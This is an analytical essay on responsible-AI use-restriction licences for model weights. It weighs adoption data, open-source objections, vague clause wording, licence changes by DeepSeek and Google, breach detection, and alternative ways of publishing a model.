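In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 174,163 models on Hugging Face that had a licence. RAIL licences covered 24.0% of them, up from 1% in September 2022, and only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1%. By downloads, RAIL licences ranked fourth, behind Apache 2.0, MIT and the Creative Commons licences.

McDuff and colleagues published a second count in May 2025, covering 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of them licensed. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% were under MIT, Apache, BSD or GPL licences. Between the two counts, the number of models with use restrictions rose from 41,700 to roughly 78,000, but their share of licensed models halved from 24.0%, because the number of licensed models grew almost fourfold. The paper's description of a continued rise in popularity therefore holds for the number of models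 but not for their share. The real fall in share was probably a little larger, because the 2025 paper treats every licence with behavioural-use clauses as a RAIL, while the earlier figure left out 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence.

Neither count measures how many developers wanted the restrictions. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model has to keep its bans, so one licensing decision in 2022 put RAIL terms on many later models. Text-to-image models were the most common type with a use-restricted licence in the 2024 count, which fits this explanation. The later fall may mean that developers turned against use restrictions, or only that they started fine-tuning other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, whose main licence has none. Downloads depend on a model's age and quality as well as its licence, so the lower rank is weak evidence that RAIL licences deter people.

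Google's experience with Gemma shows that a model with use restrictions can still be widely used. By April 2026, when it dropped the restrictions for new versions, Google had recorded more than 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants of the earlier models. Nobody knows what those figures would have been under Apache 2.0. A university group without Google's name could not expect users to accept a restrictive licence so readily.

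### Giving up the name "open source"

If the group chooses OpenRAIL-M, it cannot accurately call its model open source. When Google launched Gemma, it preferred the phrase "open model". Fortune (2024) reported that one reason was the company's terms, which Google vice president Jeanine Banks said would prohibit "nefarious" uses.

Meta called Llama open source, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI pointed to Llama 2's limit on large companies and its acceptable use policy. It argued that an open-source licence lets people decide how and where to use a technology "without the need to engage with another party". The hospital company would lose that freedom. If it could not tell whether a use was allowed, it would have to ask the university group, which might by then have lost its funding or its staff.

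The OSI repeated its complaint about the Llama 3 series in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and said that its conclusion did not depend on its new definition of open-source AI. Meta could therefore not have satisfied the OSI by publishing its training data without also changing the licence.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) went further and advised people against using the model at all. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes its January 2025 verdict on the Llama 3.1 licence, "you should not use it, nor any software released under it". The foundation mainly argued that the licence gives Meta powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through legislation. In an April 2026 post against RAIL licences, it argued instead that any software licence that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical", according to a summary in wxie (2026), *RAIL*.

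The RAIL Initiative holds that models need their own licences because they are not programs. A 2023 post to a mailing list of the GNU free-software project contains a reply to this. Asked whether models were "just data" or more like object code, the poster said that the question was not crucial, and that users need the same freedom over models as over code because models are part of what controls a system's behaviour. This is a better argument than the one from definition, which will persuade only people who already accept the foundation's ethics. Still, it shows only that control over a model matters to its user. It does not weigh the user's interest against that of the people he might use the model to harass or defraud.

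RAIL's proponents reply to the charge of usurping legislatures by arguing that legislation arrives slowly, that general rules cannot reflect the weaknesses of a particular model, and that some developers want stricter limits than the law imposes. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, calls the licences "social vehicles toward decentralized control of AI". McDuff and colleagues (2025) regard use restrictions as optional, and concede that there are justified fears that restrictive licences could slow research or confuse people.

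The FSF's objection is stronger against some bans than others. Legislatures have already prohibited much harassment and most malware, so a licence that repeats those prohibitions takes no decision away from them. The medical clause, however, can block lawful uses. A hospital may lawfully use translation software to explain test results to a patient with a doctor present, but under OpenRAIL-M the university group could forbid it. Meta's exclusion of European developers is harder still to defend as a response to slow legislation.

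Debian and similar distributions would keep the group's model out of their main collections if its licence were not open source. McDuff and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that developers whose projects depend on GPL code may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL licence for those projects. This limits a group that wants to restrict its source code or application, but matters much less if it restricts only the weights.

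### Reading and interpreting the terms

The hospital company's lawyers have probably read Apache 2.0 many times, but each restricted licence is new to them. A careful lawyer could not say for certain whether a clause on medical advice covers software that translates a discharge letter telling a patient to halve her dose. The doctor gave the advice, but the patient reads it in the model's words, and a mistranslated dose is presumably the kind of harm the drafters feared.

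Lawyers disagree about what a court would do with vague bans. *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (Mitchell, 2023) challenges the idea that vagueness alone makes a licence rule void, in reply to the lawyer Kate Downing's discussion of the enforceability of RAIL use rules. If courts ignore vague bans, the university group has gained little by including them, but if courts apply them, the company carries a risk that it cannot measure.

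The wording also varies between licences that target the same conduct. BigScience bans using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy bans harassment, abuse, threats and bullying, and Google's older Gemma policy lists examples such as content that encourages hatred. Read literally, BigScience's terms prohibit a program that writes scathing restaurant reviews, because it disparages people, but Meta's probably allow it. McDuff and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven responsible-AI licences into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medicine or military use.

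A company that builds a product on several restricted models has to follow the bans in all of their licences. McDuff and colleagues (2024) expect such a product to follow the stricter set of restrictions, but if one licence bans medical advice and another bans military use, neither is stricter.

Licence terms can also change between versions of a model. Meta issued a new licence with Llama 3.1, and *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks the differences between the two. A company that had approved the Llama 3 licence had to review the new one before upgrading.

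Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, warns that RAIL licences create legal complexity for businesses and recommends auditing the licence of every model component. The advice is reasonable, though Sonar could benefit from such audits. The GitHub audits suggest that small developers usually skip this review, so the cost falls mainly on more careful firms.

*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, the published version of the 2024 RAIL paper, proposes "standardized customization" as a remedy, in which developers choose from a common stock of clauses with fixed wording. It does not recommend a single licence, because developers of different systems have different concerns. A roboticist interviewed for the paper, for example, needed terms on the physical destruction of people and property, which a language model's licence can do without.

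Their online generator puts this into practice with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 people used it to make 308 licences, excluding obvious tests, and about half customised the list. Fixed wording saves readers from comparing three versions of the harassment ban, but they still can't recognise a licence by name, because 15 optional clauses allow 32,768 different lists. The RAIL authors cite the Creative Commons licence chooser as a precedent, but Creative Commons has only six main licences, which people who work with them soon learn.

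IEEE, the engineering standards body, has since published a standard for responsible AI licensing. McDuff and colleagues (2025) expect it could make the licences more alike and their adoption easier to track. Its value to the hospital company would depend on adoption by large publishers such as Meta and Google, which wrote their own lists of use restrictions and whose models are among those a company is most likely to consider.

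### Publishers who changed their licences

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides the clearest comparison between a restricted licence and a permissive one. It originally released its code under MIT and its weights under a licence adapted from OpenRAIL. According to DeepSeek's FAQ, developers could already use the models commercially without paying or registering, and could keep modified versions closed. They had to keep the notices and pass on the use restrictions.

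In January 2025 DeepSeek released the code and weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence, for what it called "clear open access". It said in its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". In March the company also put an updated version of its V3 model under MIT, without announcing it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

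Since the old licence already allowed nearly everything else, DeepSeek mainly gave up its list of bans and the duty to pass them on. It evidently thought these mattered less than having a licence that developers would recognise. Its earlier answers to developers' questions show why. It told them that they could use the models for "any lawful purpose" but also that the licence prohibited "illegal or hazardous activities", which left it unclear whether a lawful but hazardous activity was allowed.

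DeepSeek objected to unfamiliar licences and did not criticise use restrictions as such. Proponents of RAIL licences could therefore cite its objection in support of standardisation. But a widely used OpenRAIL text already existed, and DeepSeek could have adopted it unchanged if it had wanted to keep the restrictions.

Google gave a similar reason for moving Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. It said it was responding to feedback and wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers". Its open-source team emphasised that Apache's terms were well understood. Ars Technica, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*, connected the change to developers' frustration with the custom licence. Google did not say that its earlier worries about misuse had been mistaken, and it still restricts its models for medical developers. It may think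 the extra reading a custom licence requires is justified for a specialised medical model but not for a general one.

Both companies had competitors with simpler terms. McDuff and colleagues (2025) list Mistral, IBM's Granite, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent model families without use restrictions in their licences, so a developer who disliked the Gemma terms could choose one of those. The university group would be in a stronger position if its model translated a language that no other model handled well.

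Restrictions can also limit a publisher's own later work. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, first released its Dolma training dataset under a licence with use restrictions. It later moved Dolma to an open-data licence. According to McDuff and colleagues (2025), this enabled it to release OLMo, a language model trained on the data, under Apache 2.0.

Not every publisher has moved towards permissive terms. McDuff and colleagues (2025) report that Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back. They take such reversals as a sign that publishers care about misuse but struggle with clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. DeepSeek's and Google's statements support the point about standardisation, though neither company mentioned the courts. Meta has added a permissively licensed model, Muse Glimmer, but has not put its Llama models under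 permissive terms.

### What the publisher gains

The most valuable thing a RAIL licence could achieve is a release that would not otherwise happen. The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Licenses* argues that having to choose between sharing work and controlling its use can hinder the spread of research. If the university group would keep its model private rather than publish it without conditions, a restricted licence leaves everybody better off, including the hospital company, because even someone who dislikes the bans has more options than before.

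How often this happens is unknown. McDuff and colleagues (2024) interviewed four developers, who described the dilemma, but their answers do not show what they would have done without the licences. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise", so a ready-made text helped. The 308 licences from the generator do not settle the question either. People chose the research-only type most often, and some of those who did might otherwise have published nothing, while others might have used MIT. The argument looks weak for large companies, since DeepSeek and Google have both released newer and stronger models without the bans.

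A licence also states publicly what its author considers misuse. According to the 2025 paper, similar clauses in different licences show a consensus forming. The similarity comes partly from copying, though, since DeepSeek adapted OpenRAIL and Google took over much of OpenRAIL-M's structure. The generator's figures have a related flaw, because every licence it makes includes its 10 mandatory clauses, whether or not the user cares about them.

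A publisher could express the same norms as the bans without putting them in a licence. Microsoft releases Phi models under an open-source licence and uses the accompanying documentation to ask users to obey the law and think carefully before using the models where mistakes could do serious harm. The university group could do the same and warn hospitals about its model's error rate, which would probably tell them more than a ban on "medical advice". Unlike a warning, a ban in the licence adds the possibility of consequences for users who ignore it.

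Those consequences have mostly come from platforms. Hugging Face relied on a licence to remove the model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, and a publisher with clear terms can ask a platform to remove a derivative of its own model on the same basis. Under Apache 2.0, the publisher would have to persuade the platform on other grounds.

Some publishers may want the bans to protect themselves. A Slashdot reader suggested that Meta's restrictions let it say it never authorised the use if someone bullies a person with Llama and the victim sues Meta. Another reader replied that users' duty to obey the law and their promise to cover Meta's legal costs already protect the company. The Llama licence does contain both terms, but a promise to cover costs is worth little if the bully has no money, so Meta might still want to show a court that it had forbidden the conduct. OpenRAIL-M gives the university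 group no comparable protection beyond its bans and disclaimers.

The effect on reputation depends on the audience. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but whose licence "does not allow unethical usage", according to McDuff and colleagues (2025). A public research group that hopes to please such an agency has a reason to choose OpenRAIL. The FSF calls such licensing "unethical marketing" in an April 2026 post quoted by Slashdot. The criticism has some merit, because a model's licence tells a buyer little about how responsibly the model was made.

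### Finding out about breaches

A publisher cannot act on a breach it does not know about. McDuff and colleagues (2025), who support these licences, write that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking" and warn that without such tools people may grow cynical about the licences.

They describe three ways open-source developers detect violations: automatic code scans, manual reviews, and community reports. A scan of the hospital company's software could show that it contains the university group's model, but not whether a nurse used it to interpret a blood test.

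Some technical methods can help to trace a model. With fingerprinting, the publisher trains the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, and can later use the prompt to test whether a chatbot is a copy. Watermarking leaves a statistical pattern in the model's outputs, so a defamatory leaflet might be traceable to the model that generated it. Both methods identify only the model, so someone still has to decide whether the leaflet was defamatory and find the person who printed it. A user who holds the weights can also retrain the model or change how it generates text, which may weaken the fingerprint or watermark.

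A large company may be able to monitor where its models appear, but McDuff and colleagues expect academic groups and small organisations, which make up many of their generator's users, to struggle. They suggest a public place for reporting violations, modelled on an online forum where people ask questions about open-source licences. This would help with breaches that outsiders can see, such as a model page that has dropped the bans, but it would help harassment victims less, because they have no reason to know which model their harasser used.

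Developers can also "short-circuit" a model by training it to fail at particular tasks. This prevents casual misuse without monitoring, and the model can still have an open-source licence as long as recipients are allowed to undo the training. Determined attackers will undo it, but they would also have ignored use restrictions in a licence.

### Other ways to publish the model

A publisher who finds the bans too costly can keep some of their benefits by other means:

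| Method | What the publisher keeps | What the publisher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL licence with standard clauses | Bans that bind whoever accepts them, and grounds for a complaint | Open-source status and users who avoid unfamiliar terms |
| Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy | A familiar licence and a public statement of norms | Confidence that the policy binds anyone |
| OpenMDW | Permissive terms written for models | Any say over use |
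| Gated download | A record of who accepted the terms | Anonymous access, and control once copies circulate |
| Apache 2.0 with trained refusals | A familiar licence and an obstacle to casual misuse | Protection against people who retrain the model |

Separate usage policies work best when they add few requirements to the licence. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a short policy in which it asks users to comply with the law. A user who follows the law satisfies both documents, so it hardly matters which one prevails, but it matters a good deal for Alibaba's Qwen policy, which has more requirements than Apache 2.0. Publishers who want binding bans should put them in the licence, and those who don't should say that the policy is only guidance.

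OpenMDW, a licence from the Linux Foundation, addresses one argument for RAIL licences, that open-source licences were not written for models. It covers weights, data, documentation and code in a single permissive grant and explicitly places no conditions on outputs. This removes doubts about which parts of a release the licence covers. McDuff and colleagues' interviewees complained that existing licences did not fit models and datasets and that they set no limits on use. OpenMDW would address only the first complaint, because it does nothing to prevent misuse.

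Gating means making people accept the terms before they can download the weights, and developers can use it with any licence. The university group would know who had accepted its bans, but not who had received the model from someone else. Gating also makes work for honest users. Everyone who installed the hospital software might need an account and an approval, unless the company shipped the weights itself.

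The FSF would leave misuse to legislation and public action. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, the FSF said licence bans on harmful practices would not achieve their goal. Its April 2026 post recommends strong copyleft, public support for tools that respect users' freedom, and organisations that can afford to enforce copyleft. Someone whose neighbour is using a free model to harass her still has to rely on the police or a civil court, as she would if he had used a restricted model and the publisher did nothing.

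Legislation, which RAIL's proponents described as lagging behind, now also covers some of the uses that these licences restrict. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime from profiling alone, which is close to one of BigScience's examples. The law applies to a police force whichever model it uses and whether or not it accepted a licence. However, it permits some crime analysis that BigScience forbids, and it does not apply outside the EU's jurisdiction. A publisher who objects to predictive policing everywhere therefore still has a reason to write the ban into its licence, although every hospital, school and translator using the model would then have to read it too.
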